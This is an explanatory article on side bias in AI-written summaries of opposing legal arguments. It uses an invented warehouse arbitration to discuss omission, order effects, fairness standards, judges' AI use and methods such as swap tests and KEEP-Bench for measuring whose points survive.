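# Side bias in AI summaries of opposing arguments

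## What does it mean for a summary to favour one side?

Side bias is a systematic tendency to summarise one party's case better than the other's for reasons unrelated to the merits. Human summarisers can have it too. It matters more now because anyone who must decide between two sides can have a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) condense both cases in seconds. Courts and arbitrators are the obvious users. Officials who weigh objections to a plan could also use such summaries, as could the judge in debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or another model picks the winner.

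In a small, invented commercial arbitration, a contractor installed a cooling system in a food warehouse, and the warehouse owner has not paid the last instalment of $180,000. The contractor, as claimant, files thirty pages that make twelve points. Ten concern good workmanship, such as finishing on time, using parts that matched the specification and training the staff. The other two are that the owner ran the system for two months without complaint, and that a power cut caused the breakdown that followed. The owner, as respondent, files ten pages that make four points. The owner argues that the contract makes the last payment due only when the owner signs an acceptance certificate, which the owner never did; that an engineer found the compressor too small for the building; that stock spoiled when the system failed, and its value should come off the bill; and that the contractor delivered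 the manuals late.

The arbitrator has a dozen other files open and asks a language model for a single page, about 400 words.

### How a point goes missing

A language model writes that page one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Software first splits the instruction and the two submissions into tokens, and from these the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This doesn't require a list of the sixteen points with half of them crossed out. The summary omits a point when no sentence about it becomes likely enough before the page is full. Many recent models do write working notes first, and the notes may well contain such a list, but the model produces them in the same way. How likely a sentence is depends on the text the model learned from, the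 ratings people gave to its answers during training, the arbitrator's instruction, and the phrasing and position of the passages in the file.

Some of the cutting needed to reduce forty pages to one loses no substance, since the contractor's points about punctuality and parts can share a sentence and both sides' lawyers have padded their arguments. After that, the summary has to drop points of substance or shrink them to a phrase, and each of those points belongs to one side or the other.

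A summary most plainly disadvantages a side when it omits one of that side's points, such as the certificate. The order of the texts can also matter. An order effect is a change in the summary caused only by where a text stood in the input. For example, if the arbitrator pastes in the contractor's submission first, and the owner's points survive less often than they would have if the owner's submission had come first, the order has put the owner at a disadvantage. Framing is the wording, tone and emphasis a summary uses to present a point it has kept, and it can harm a side even when every point survives. "The owner refuses to pay" and "the owner has withheld the last instalment" describe the same conduct, and so do "the contractor explains" and "the contractor alleges", but most parties would care which version the summary used.

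These routes overlap. An order effect, for instance, usually shows up as an omission or a change of tone. For measurement, it is more useful to divide side bias by the kind of damage it does. With inclusion bias, the summary leaves out more of one side's points. With misrepresentation bias, it more often misstates one side's points or credits them to the wrong party. In the warehouse case, a page that left out the certificate clause would show the damage inclusion bias does. A page that said the owner "accepted" the system, when the owner had only admitted to using it, would contain a misrepresentation, and a serious one, because the dispute is about acceptance.

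Researchers who grade summaries have two older terms that match this division. Faithfulness is how well the source supports everything in the summary, and coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary includes. A perfectly faithful page can still cause the owner to lose, since a summary of only the contractor's twelve points may contain no false sentences. Omissions are also harder to catch than misstatements. The arbitrator can find a misstatement by checking a sentence from the page against the file, but finding an omission requires reading the forty pages that the summary was supposed to replace.

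### Bad luck and weak cases

One summary that drops the certificate clause does not establish side bias. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so a second run on the same file may well keep the clause. This randomness hardly matters to the owner, because an arbitrator who reads only the first page will decide without the clause, but it limits what one summary can show about the model. Suppose the model summarises a hundred disputes, with decisive points spread evenly between the sides, and omits a decisive point in ten of them. If five omissions hurt claimants and five hurt respondents, that suggests the model is simply unreliable. A nine-to-one split is harder to attribute to chance, because ten tosses of a fair coin come out at least that lopsided only about one time in fifty.

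Even then, the bias may be against some feature that respondents' submissions tended to share, such as coming second in the file, being shorter or being less well written, rather than against respondents as such. No model summarises enough disputes involving the same warehouse owner to have a tendency against that owner in particular. The tendency has to depend on a feature that recurs from case to case, and a large part of the research is finding out which one.

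Bias is harder to distinguish from a difference in merit. If the owner had filed four weak points, an accurate summary would make the owner's case look weak, and the owner would have no grounds for complaint. An uneven summary is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Experimenters usually address this by holding the merits fixed and changing something that should make no difference. In a swap test, an experimenter has a model summarise the same material twice, with the order of the sides reversed the second time, and compares the results. Because the arguments are the same in both runs, they cannot explain a difference that recurs over many such pairs. However, the test does not detect a bias against the owner that is equally strong in both orders.

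### Three standards of fairness

Whether a summary is unfair depends on what a fair one would look like, and there are at least three reasonable standards. A fair summary could give each side equal space. It could instead give each side space in proportion to its share of the input, so that a party who wrote three quarters of the material gets three quarters of the summary. Or it could divide the space according to the weight of each side's arguments.

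They give different results in the warehouse case. Suppose a point normally takes 50 words, so the page holds eight. Suppose also that an experienced lawyer who reads the whole file thinks only five of the sixteen points could decide the outcome: two from the contractor (the months of use and the power cut) and three from the owner (the certificate, the compressor and the spoiled stock). The lawyer would give each of those five 80 words. The last column below shows the inclusion gap, here the share of the contractor's points that a summary keeps minus the share of the owner's points that it keeps.

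| Standard | Contractor's words | Owner's words | Contractor's points kept | Owner's points kept | Inclusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 200 | 200 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | −67 points |
| Proportion to input | 300 | 100 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 |
| Weight of arguments | 160 | 240 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | −58 points |

The contractor's share of the same page ranges from 40 to 75 per cent, depending on which principle the summary follows. The inclusion gap is zero only on the proportional page, so anyone who treats a zero gap as fair has already chosen proportionality as the standard, unless they count only the points that matter or weight the points in some way.

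Equal space is easy to check, and a party cannot get more of it by writing more. It works well when the two sides have about equally much to say. When they don't, the party with the complicated case gets too little space, while the other has room for minor points such as late manuals. Proportional space can be allotted without judging the merits, which is attractive in a tool that is not supposed to judge them, but it favours the party that writes more. The contractor split good workmanship into ten points, and a party with more money for lawyers can usually do the same.

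The arbitrator would want a good assistant to give each point space according to its weight, but judging weight is close to the arbitrator's own job. A partial solution is for the assistant to ask only whether the decision *could* depend on a point, not whether the point is right. By that test, the certificate clause deserves space even if the contractor has a complete reply to it. But applying the test can still require a legal judgement. Whether two months of use can stand in for a signed certificate is a question of law. A model that leans towards "no" will tend to treat the months of use as a side issue and drop them, so the arbitrator will never learn that there was a question to decide.

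### Who reads such summaries

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, a little over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

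Few judges ticked summarising in the list of uses. Of the 110 judges who answered the question, 30.0% ticked legal research and 15.5% ticked document review. Every other specific use stayed below 10%, so at most ten judges ticked "summarize text or audio". The true number may be slightly higher, since one judge who had chosen "other" described summarising large documents and another described reading briefs. Jaitley and colleagues also give 31.8% for a broader group that combines document review, chronologies, summaries and analysis, but that figure probably counts some judges more than once. Their total for drafting and editing, 16.4%, equals the sum of its four component shares, as it would if they had added up ticks instead of people. None of this shows what the judges were summarising, which matters because a hearing transcript raises different worries from a pair of opposing briefs.

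The survey shows that some federal judges have AI summarise material for their work, but it is weak evidence of how many, and it is now a year old. The response rate was 22.3% overall and 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied. Jaitley and colleagues warn that interest in AI, or discomfort about admitting to its use, may have affected who answered. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used an AI tool at work, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be about 91%. The true share is surely nowhere near either end, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. The answers are also slightly unreliable, since fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting that they used one of the listed tools, and judges may not know what their clerks do.

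The evidence about arbitrators is mostly anecdotal. In a speech on access to justice, Sookman (2026) mentioned an arbitrator whose decision was overturned by a Quebec court because it relied on reasons that a language model had fabricated. Fabrication is a worse failure than a lopsided summary, but the case shows that a language model's output has reached an actual award. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI Arbitrator for some disputes.

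Canada has gone furthest in writing down what judges may do. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024), which oversees federally appointed judges, noted in its first guidelines that some judges were using AI tools and that others might be using generative AI without realising it. Canadian Lawyer found that these guidelines were shaping judges' approach in eleven courts.

The Council replaced those guidelines on 20 October 2026 with a second edition that sorts judges' uses of AI into three classes. Vernier (2026) reports in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* that the permitted class includes summaries, if the judge verifies them afterwards, and chronologies, if the facts in them are undisputed. Looking for inconsistencies in the evidence counts as high-risk and needs independent verification. Judges may not use AI to settle questions of law or fact or to assess credibility,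 and they may not put court documents into tools outside the court's control.

In June, Richard Wagner, Canada's chief justice and the Council's chair, distinguished between summarising and ruling. He said that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse facts and law "with a view to obtain a judgment" (Bronskill, 2026). The warehouse case suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain, because a summary that allots space by weight already reflects a view on which questions of law and fact are live. Vernier's account gives no condition for summaries like the one on chronologies, although a summary of two opposing submissions consists largely of disputed facts. Verification helps most with misstatements. It will catch omissions only if the judge goes back to the full submissions, and a judge who has time to do that has less need of a summary.

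The parties may not be able to help either. According to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026), individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't disclose a law clerk's work. Courts as institutions, however, should be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their tools. A litigant in the warehouse owner's position may therefore never see the summary that left out the certificate clause, and has to rely on the judge's own checking and whatever testing the court did before approving the tool.

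## How can side bias be measured?

A court testing a summarising tool before approving it needs a score that gets worse when the tool treats one side worse than the other. The scores developers have long used for summaries do not do this. Newer methods come closer, but they rely on language models for most of the grading, and those models have their own biases.

### Why the usual scores miss it

ROUGE and BERTScore are two standard scores. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the word sequences that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

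*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with similarity of meaning. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context, and the software matches each token to the closest one in the other text. Averaging the similarity scores over the summary's tokens gives precision, which is high when everything in the summary resembles something in the text it is compared with. Averaging them over the other text's tokens gives recall, which is high when everything in that text has a counterpart in the summary. The usual BERTScore combines the two.

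In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tried both scores on a toy debate about office spending. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The last column below is for their own method, which is explained further down.

| Summary of the debate | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
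|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate, but in different words | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that is wrong about two of the three speakers. An invented example shows why. "John supports spending on doughnuts and Paul opposes it" contains eight pairs of neighbouring words. Swapping the two names keeps five of those pairs but makes the sentence false about both men. "Buying doughnuts has John's backing but not Paul's" is true and shares no pair with the original. BERTScore gives this paraphrase some credit because "backing" and "supports" have similar embeddings, but it can still rate a false sentence that reuses the original's words above a true one that doesn't.

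Another weakness of a single total for the whole summary is that dropping three of the claimant's points can produce the same score as dropping three of the respondent's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, add that the human summaries researchers use for comparison can be lopsided too. They instead estimate what share of a summary's words comes from each group and compare it with that group's share of the source. They call a summary unfair if any group gets less than 80% of its share of the source.

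In the warehouse case, the contractor wrote three quarters of the material, so a page would pass if at least 60% of it came from the contractor and at least 20% from the owner. A page that gave the sides equal space would fail. Zhang and colleagues allow for other targets, including equal shares, but with any target the measure depends only on each side's share of the summary, not on which of its arguments appear.

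### Counting the points that survive

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, count points instead of words. They had models summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, then graded the summaries in four steps:

1. A language model lists the relevant facts in the ruling and, separately, the steps in the court's reasoning.
2. A model labels each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one chosen party, such as the defence in a criminal case.
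3. A model checks each item against the summary and answers yes or no, accepting a paraphrase as a yes.
4. The researchers take the share of favourable items that survived and subtract the share of unfavourable ones.

The result is an inclusion gap, and a positive gap means the summary leans towards the chosen party. Knowing who made a point isn't quite enough to label it, although it makes two opposing submissions look easier to label than a ruling. For example, the warehouse owner's submission admits that the owner used the system, and that admission helps the contractor.

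The gap also depends on how finely the grader splits the submissions into points. In the warehouse case, the proportional page kept six of the contractor's twelve points and two of the owner's four, for a gap of zero. Suppose the contractor's six were the months of use, the power cut and four of the ten points about workmanship. If the grader counts good workmanship as a single point, the contractor has kept three out of three, and the gap for the same summary becomes +50 percentage points. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the list of points before any summary exists and using it for every summary they compare. The size of the gap is still partly arbitrary, but any change in it has to come from the summaries.

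A swap test makes that kind of comparison. In the following invented example, sides A and B each make ten points, and a model summarises the dispute once in each order.

| Order of the texts | A's points kept | B's points kept | Inclusion gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +0.3 |
| B first | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −0.1 |

Half the sum of the two gaps, +0.1, is the lean towards A that remains whichever text comes first. Half the difference, 0.2, is the order effect, which here favours the side that goes first. It adds to the lean when A is first (0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3) and subtracts from it when B is first (0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1). A tester who tried only the order with A first would have reported a lean towards A three times as large as the lasting one.

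The lasting lean could come from a bias against B, from B's points being weaker or harder to compress, or from chance. If every point had an independent, even chance of being kept in a summary, luck would typically move the estimated lean by about 0.16 in either direction, which is more than the 0.1 in the example. Averaging over ten such pairs of summaries would reduce that to 0.05. To support a claim about the model rather than about one dispute, the pairs also have to come from different disputes.

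*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for compressed texts that includes a thorough swap test. Each of 400 cases contained two parallel chains of evidence. The researchers arranged the passages in 14 ways, varying the distance between the chains, their position in the text and their order. Each chain appeared in both the earlier and the later position, so its content could not explain an advantage for whichever came first.

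### Rebuilding each side's case from the summary

Checking whether a summary includes each point reveals omissions, but it can miss points credited to the wrong party. The method Cunningham and colleagues developed for European Parliament debates tests attribution directly. They give a language model the finished summary and one speaker's name, but not the speech. The model writes out what the summary conveys about that speaker under fixed headings, including the issue, position, arguments and any proposals. The researchers then use BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the original speech, and do this for every speaker.

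If the summary attributes Paul's opinion to John, both reconstructions are wrong. If it leaves Ringo out, there is nothing to reconstruct for him. The reversed and incomplete summaries of the doughnut debate therefore fall to about 0.5 in the last column of the table. The paraphrase now ranks slightly above them, as it should, but still far below the faithful summary. The final comparison still uses BERTScore, so rewording still lowers the score.

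Splitting the score into recall and precision separates omission from distortion. Low recall means that much of the speech is missing from the reconstruction, so the summary left it out. Low precision means that the reconstruction contains things the speech does not support. Lower recall for one party's speakers than for another's suggests inclusion bias, and a difference in precision suggests misrepresentation bias. Cunningham and colleagues adapted this division from Steen and Markert's *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which used the term "hallucination bias" for unsupported content that features one group more than another.

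Precision and recall have to be read together. Standard BERTScore software scores an empty reconstruction as zero on both. Cunningham and colleagues changed the precision to 1, reasoning that a summary cannot misquote someone it never mentions. This is sensible, but a party whose speakers the summary ignores will then have a high precision score.

Recall also tends to be lower for long speeches, because a short reconstruction can match less of them. If a page gave the warehouse parties equal space, the contractor's thirty-page submission would probably get lower recall than the owner's ten-page one. Precision may also miss the misstatement that matters most. If the page wrongly said the owner had "accepted" the system, the reconstruction would repeat the error, but the false word would still closely match parts of the owner's submission, which discusses acceptance at length.

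### Requiring every point

Averages can hide a fatal omission. A page that keeps nine of ten points scores 90%, even if the tenth is the certificate clause. Man and colleagues use a stricter measure, which they call All Proposition Recall. They begin with a list of the propositions that a reader needs to answer a question. A proposition survives if the shortened text states it or if a reader could infer it unambiguously from that text alone. Each one gets a 1 if it survives and a 0 if it doesn't, and the score for the case is the product:

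All Proposition Recall = z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ

One missing proposition makes the whole product zero. The benchmark result is the share of cases that score 1.

They prefer this to the common practice of checking whether a reader can still answer the question correctly, because the reader may do so through prior knowledge or a lucky shortcut. An arbitrator could likewise reach the right result from a bad summary, and that result would be little evidence of how the next case would turn out.

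The measure is strict. If a dispute has five essential points and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving, all five survive in only 59% of summaries. Grading mistakes accumulate in the same way. GPT-5.2, the grader, agreed with human annotators on 93% of individual propositions. If its mistakes were independent, it would grade every proposition correctly in only about three quarters of four-proposition cases, although not every mistake would change the verdict on the case.

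All Proposition Recall can't detect side bias by itself, and wasn't designed to, because it gives the same zero whether the missing point belonged to the claimant or the respondent. A tester would also have to record whose points were missing and check whether most belonged to one side. Someone also has to decide which points are essential. Man and colleagues could decide this in advance because they constructed their own cases, but the parties to a real dispute would argue about it.

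### When some points matter more

The inclusion gap gives late manuals the same weight as the missing certificate. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses a question about the number of planets to illustrate the general problem. An answer that omits "eight planets" gets the same recall as one that omits the statement that Venus is a planet, although only the first fails to answer the question.

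Weights can reverse the sign of a gap. The invented summary with A first kept seven of A's ten points and four of B's ten. Suppose each side has three decisive points worth 5 each and seven minor points worth 1 each, for a total of 22. If the summary kept only A's minor points, A keeps 7 of 22, or 32%. If it also kept all three of B's decisive points and one minor point, B keeps 16 of 22, or 73%. The unweighted gap of +0.3 in A's favour then becomes a weighted gap of about −0.4.

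The difficulty is where the weights come from. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

importance = α × relevance + β × centrality

The researcher chooses α and β, and the method can then keep only the highest-ranked facts as the ones a good answer should contain. In a legal dispute, this leaves a model to decide the hardest question, which is how much each fact matters. If the grader, like the summariser, treats two months of use as no substitute for a signed certificate, it will give those months a low weight, and a summary that omits them will look fair.

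A checklist score can weight some items more than others even when no one sets explicit weights. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) grades legal summaries against a checklist of 26 expert-designed items, such as the filing date and the remedies sought. It pools the values found under all the items, so an item with ten values counts ten times as much as an item with one. That may be reasonable for an overall grade, but in a test for side bias it would favour whichever party had more to list.

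A yes-or-no check of whether a summary keeps each point also ignores how fully the summary presents it. An example summary in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a paper on political news, gives the size and detailed provisions of the Democrats' infrastructure plan but says only that the Republicans also made a proposal. The check would count both proposals as kept.

### How far can the graders be trusted?

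*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels sway models that grade other models' work. Researchers call such a model an "LLM judge", but "grader" avoids confusion with the judges who decide cases. For each document, one language model wrote two summaries that differed only in wording. Two people compared 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 ties while the other called 92 ties.

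Five small open models then made 1,000 comparisons each, first without labels and then with one summary marked as a language model's work and the other as the work of older software. In another condition, the summaries carried credible-looking badges that gave no relevant information. The table shows how often each grader preferred the summary that the first set of labels marked as a language model's work.

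| Grader | No labels | Source labels | Uninformative badges | Source labels, evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 | 39 (925 ties) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 680 | 42 (920 ties) |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 (825 ties) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 230 | 68 (872 ties) |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 | 51 (895 ties) |

The graders split roughly evenly without labels, but three of the five chose the same summary every time when labels were added. It is less clear what the graders were responding to. When the researchers swapped the labels, every grader still chose the same summary at least 750 times. When the two texts were identical, graders almost always declared a tie.

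The last column shows Proof-Before-Preference, the remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose. The grader first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, supporting each note with a quotation or reference. It cannot change the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. With this method, the graders declared ties in most comparisons and divided the rest almost evenly. Asking them to consider the same four criteria without locking any notes worked much less well. Mistral 7B, for example, still preferred one summary by 920 to 4.

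This is promising, but nearly all the pairs were true ties, so a grader that had merely become less likely to pick a winner would also have done well. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and their graders were far weaker than today's best models.

Stronger graders can also be biased. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give four documents a mark out of ten for their writing. He changed only the file name, which gave no author, a person's name or a chatbot's name. Across 10,944 marks, the average effects were mostly 0.2 points or less. But on a single document, changing the name could move a model's average mark by as much as 0.39 points for GPT, 0.85 for Claude and 0.68 for Gemini. The direction also varied between documents. When the file name gave Claude's name instead of a rival chatbot's, Claude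 marked one document 0.56 points lower and another 0.75 points higher. Biases like these could distort the grading of a single dispute even if they cancelled out over a hundred.

Claims about authorship affect a grader more consistently when it is told that the work is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. The average was about 4.9 when the selections were labeled "your own selection" and 4.5 when they were credited to another language model, regardless of which model had made them. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) lists further known biases, including preferences for longer texts and for texts in a particular position. Because the order of the texts can affect a grader, a careful swap test also varies the order in which the grader sees the two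 sides' points. It also hides who wrote the summary and, where possible, the party names.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) alters one fact in the source, such as who had to sign the certificate, and measures how much this changes the probability that a language model assigns to the existing summary, without asking a grader for an opinion. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't contain the fact. The method distinguished omissions consistently with four open models. However, the change in probability also depended on how the source was worded, which is a drawback when the two sides write in different styles.

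Most of the experiments on labels asked for an overall mark or preference. Whether a page mentions a certificate clause is a narrower question, so a label is less likely to influence the answer. Human checks of narrow tasks are also more reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues asked three experts to check the reconstructions for 30 speakers, and the experts judged the reconstructions 96% accurate, or 97.5% by majority vote. The scores also stayed fairly similar when any of three other models replaced the reconstructing model, with correlations of at least 0.74. After 160 hours of human annotation, Dou and colleagues found that open models could grade against the team's checklist about as well as GPT-5.

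Deciding whom a text favours is harder. Cho and colleagues asked three people with Swiss legal training whether whole summaries favoured the chosen party. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 for criminal cases and only 0.28 for private disputes. These results give little reason to trust a model's labels for single points, though they don't test those labels directly. The choice of grading model could also reverse a result. For ordinary summaries of private disputes, the gap in facts was +0.03 with one model and −0.04 with another.

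A grader with high overall accuracy can still mismeasure side bias, because its mistakes can fall mainly on one side. Suppose a grader is right about 96% of points, the sides have equally many, and every mistake is overlooking a respondent's point that the summary contains. The respondent's measured share is then 8 percentage points too low, which creates a false gap between the sides. The average gaps in facts that Cho and colleagues reported were all smaller than 5 points. Anyone checking a grader therefore needs its error rate for each side separately.

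## Which arguments get left out?

An inclusion gap measures how much more one side lost than the other, but not what kinds of points the summary dropped. Besides a point's position in the input, three things seem to make it more likely to be left out. The party may have given it little text. It may be a condition or exception attached to a bolder claim, and the summary can include the claim without it. Or it may be one step in an argument that needs every step to work.

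Man and colleagues built KEEP-Bench around similar difficulties. Its 4,102 cases fall into three settings:

- Imbalanced evidence (1,838 cases). An open question has three or four valid answers. Some of them get long passages of text, while each minority answer gets a single sentence.
- Conditional evidence (1,364 cases). A chain of two to four facts leads to the answer, and one of those facts holds only under a stated condition.
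- Parallel evidence (900 cases). A name in the question could refer to either of two things, and each reading has its own chain of two to four facts.

In each case, a model received a question and a text, and had to shorten the text to four to nine sentences. The texts averaged about 3,100 tokens, and every model could take in at least ten times as much. For the imbalanced cases, the models were also told to include as many distinct perspectives as the text supported, and were given worked examples.

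Man and colleagues tested thirteen general language models and four specialised compression tools. The table gives results for six of the language models, as percentages of cases. In every column except "Condition kept", a summary counts only if it preserves everything on the list for that case.

| Model | All views kept, science | All views kept, policy | Condition kept | Condition and all steps kept | Both chains complete |
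|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.9 | 65.8 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 57.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 65.0 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63.2 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3 | 22.6 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.3 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 44.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 34.5 | 51.6 | 23.5 | 13.0 |

The specialised tools did far worse, and none of them kept everything in as many as 10% of cases overall. The test did not include the largest current models. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their makers' small, cheap models, and none of the open models had more than about 32 billion parameters. Larger models would probably do better, since the overall score within the Gemma family rose from 5.5% for the smallest model to 66.8% for the largest. The table is therefore a better guide to which kinds of content models tend to leave out than to how often the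 best models of late 2026 do so.

### Points with little text behind them

One of the imbalanced cases is a question about time limits for returning something bought online. Several paragraphs describe the rules in the European Union, China and Japan. Only one sentence, in the middle of a paragraph about EU law, covers Australia, where shoppers have no automatic right to return something because they changed their mind. A summary that leaves this out fails the case.

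Lack of room doesn't explain most of the failures. The models had nine sentences to cover four views. With that limit, Gemma-4-31B kept every view in 68% of the imbalanced cases, compared with 55% when the limit was five sentences and 76% when it was seventeen.

Performance also depended heavily on the subject. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 60.3% on science to 22.6% on policy, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 45.5% to 65.0%. A court that tested a tool on building disputes could not assume it would get the same results on employment claims.

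These scores don't show that the missing views were the single-sentence ones, because omitting a dominant view counts the same as omitting a minority view. In a case with three dominant views and one minority view, a score of 70% could mean that summaries include the minority view 70% of the time and always include the others. It could also mean that every view appears about 91% of the time, in which case the amount of text makes no difference. A version of the same cases with equal text for every view would have settled this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

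### Conditions and exceptions

The evidence on qualifiers is more direct, because Man and colleagues scored the condition separately. In one case, the question is how many wildlife species live where a plant called thornvine grows. One survey from the last century put the number at 45,000, but according to the text, other surveys found different numbers. A summary that gives the number without mentioning the survey presents one old count as settled fact.

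Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the condition in about one case in six, and GPT-5.4-mini lost it in half. All of them had worked examples and instructions to keep the condition. With the same instructions but no examples, Gemma-4-31B kept it in 61.5% of cases instead of 85.2%. An arbitrator who just asks for a one-page summary gives neither instructions nor examples, so the scores in the table may overstate how well the models would do for that use.

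Dropping a qualifier favours whichever party gains from the bolder claim, which may be the party that wrote the qualifier. If the warehouse owner's engineer had found the compressor too small "on days above 30 degrees", omitting those words would make the owner's complaint look stronger than it is. The contract makes the last payment due *only when the owner signs an acceptance certificate*. Without that condition, the last payment simply appears to be due, which is the contractor's case. In a contract dispute, dropping qualifiers will often favour the party relying on the general rule over the party relying on an exception. The summary also misstates the claim that the missing words qualified.

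### Arguments with several steps

Suppose the owner's certificate argument needs five steps: the contract ties the last payment to a certificate, only the owner can sign it, the owner never signed it, using the system doesn't replace the certificate, and the owner never waived the requirement. The contractor's answer needs two: the owner used the system for two months, and use on that scale amounts to acceptance. If each step independently has a 90% chance of staying in the summary, the arbitrator sees the owner's full argument only 59% of the time (0.9⁵, as with the five essential points in the earlier example) and the contractor's 81% of the time (0.9²).

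The side with the longer argument loses more, even though the model treats every step alike. If the grader counted each step as a point, the inclusion gap would not show this, because each side keeps 90% of its steps on average and the expected gap is therefore zero.

The 90% figure is about right for the better models in KEEP-Bench. The parallel cases each contain four, six or eight facts. If each fact had an independent 90% chance of being kept, all of them would be kept in 56% of these cases. Gemma-4-31B kept them all in 57.6%.

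Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If a summary kept or dropped each argument as a block, both arguments would survive 90% of the time, regardless of length. Some weaker tools do roughly this, keeping one branch of the evidence and dropping the other. Stronger models seem to lose single steps instead. In 991 cases where all four Gemma models had lost something, Man and colleagues found that the smallest model missed exactly one fact 15.8% of the time, and the largest did so 61.0% of the time. Losing one fact is better than losing four, but either loss breaks the chain, and readers have less reason to suspect a gap in a nearly complete argument.

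Omissions do less harm when a side's points do not depend on each other. If a respondent has three defences, each sufficient by itself and each with a 90% chance of appearing in the summary, the summary will omit all three only once in a thousand times. A claimant who has to prove every element of a claim is therefore more exposed to omissions than a respondent who needs one good defence.

A missing step also matters less if the reader can supply it. In a small pilot study, Man and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 200 questions from the parallel setting, each with two correct answers. It found both answers 94.0% of the time from the full text, 96.0% from summaries that had kept every fact, and 11.5% from summaries that had not. The facts were fictional, so the model could not have known them already. An arbitrator knows the law and may think to ask whether the contract required a certificate, but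 could not guess that the owner never signed one.

### Recognising an incomplete summary

An arbitrator might ask a second model to check the summary for omissions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark for court work, gives some reason to doubt that this would help. It covers summaries of rulings, searches for precedents, lists of legal issues and analyses of evidence, but the models don't write any of these themselves. They read a case document and answer yes or no to a prepared statement, such as a summary from which the researchers had removed something legally important.

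Omission was the hardest of the eight risks for the thirteen models tested, with a mean F1 score of 0.450. (F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and this version weights yes and no answers equally.) GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.533 on omission and 0.933 on hallucination, which here means invented facts, cases or statutes. On omissions from summaries, the models were right 60% of the time on average, compared with 58% for always giving the more common answer.

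In one example, Korea's Supreme Court found a mortgage contract void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave this outcome but left out the evidence about the plaintiff's capacity and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

These results need some caution, partly because they rest on only 180 judgments about omission, drawn from 36 source items. The sample prompts for the mortgage ruling also ask whether the summary is *accurate*, and "yes" is a defensible answer for a summary that is true but incomplete. On omissions from precedent searches, the models were right 33% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%. A score that low suggests that the models and the researchers understood the question differently. At a minimum, though, asking a model whether a summary is accurate is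 a poor way to find out what is missing from it.

### Minority views in public consultations

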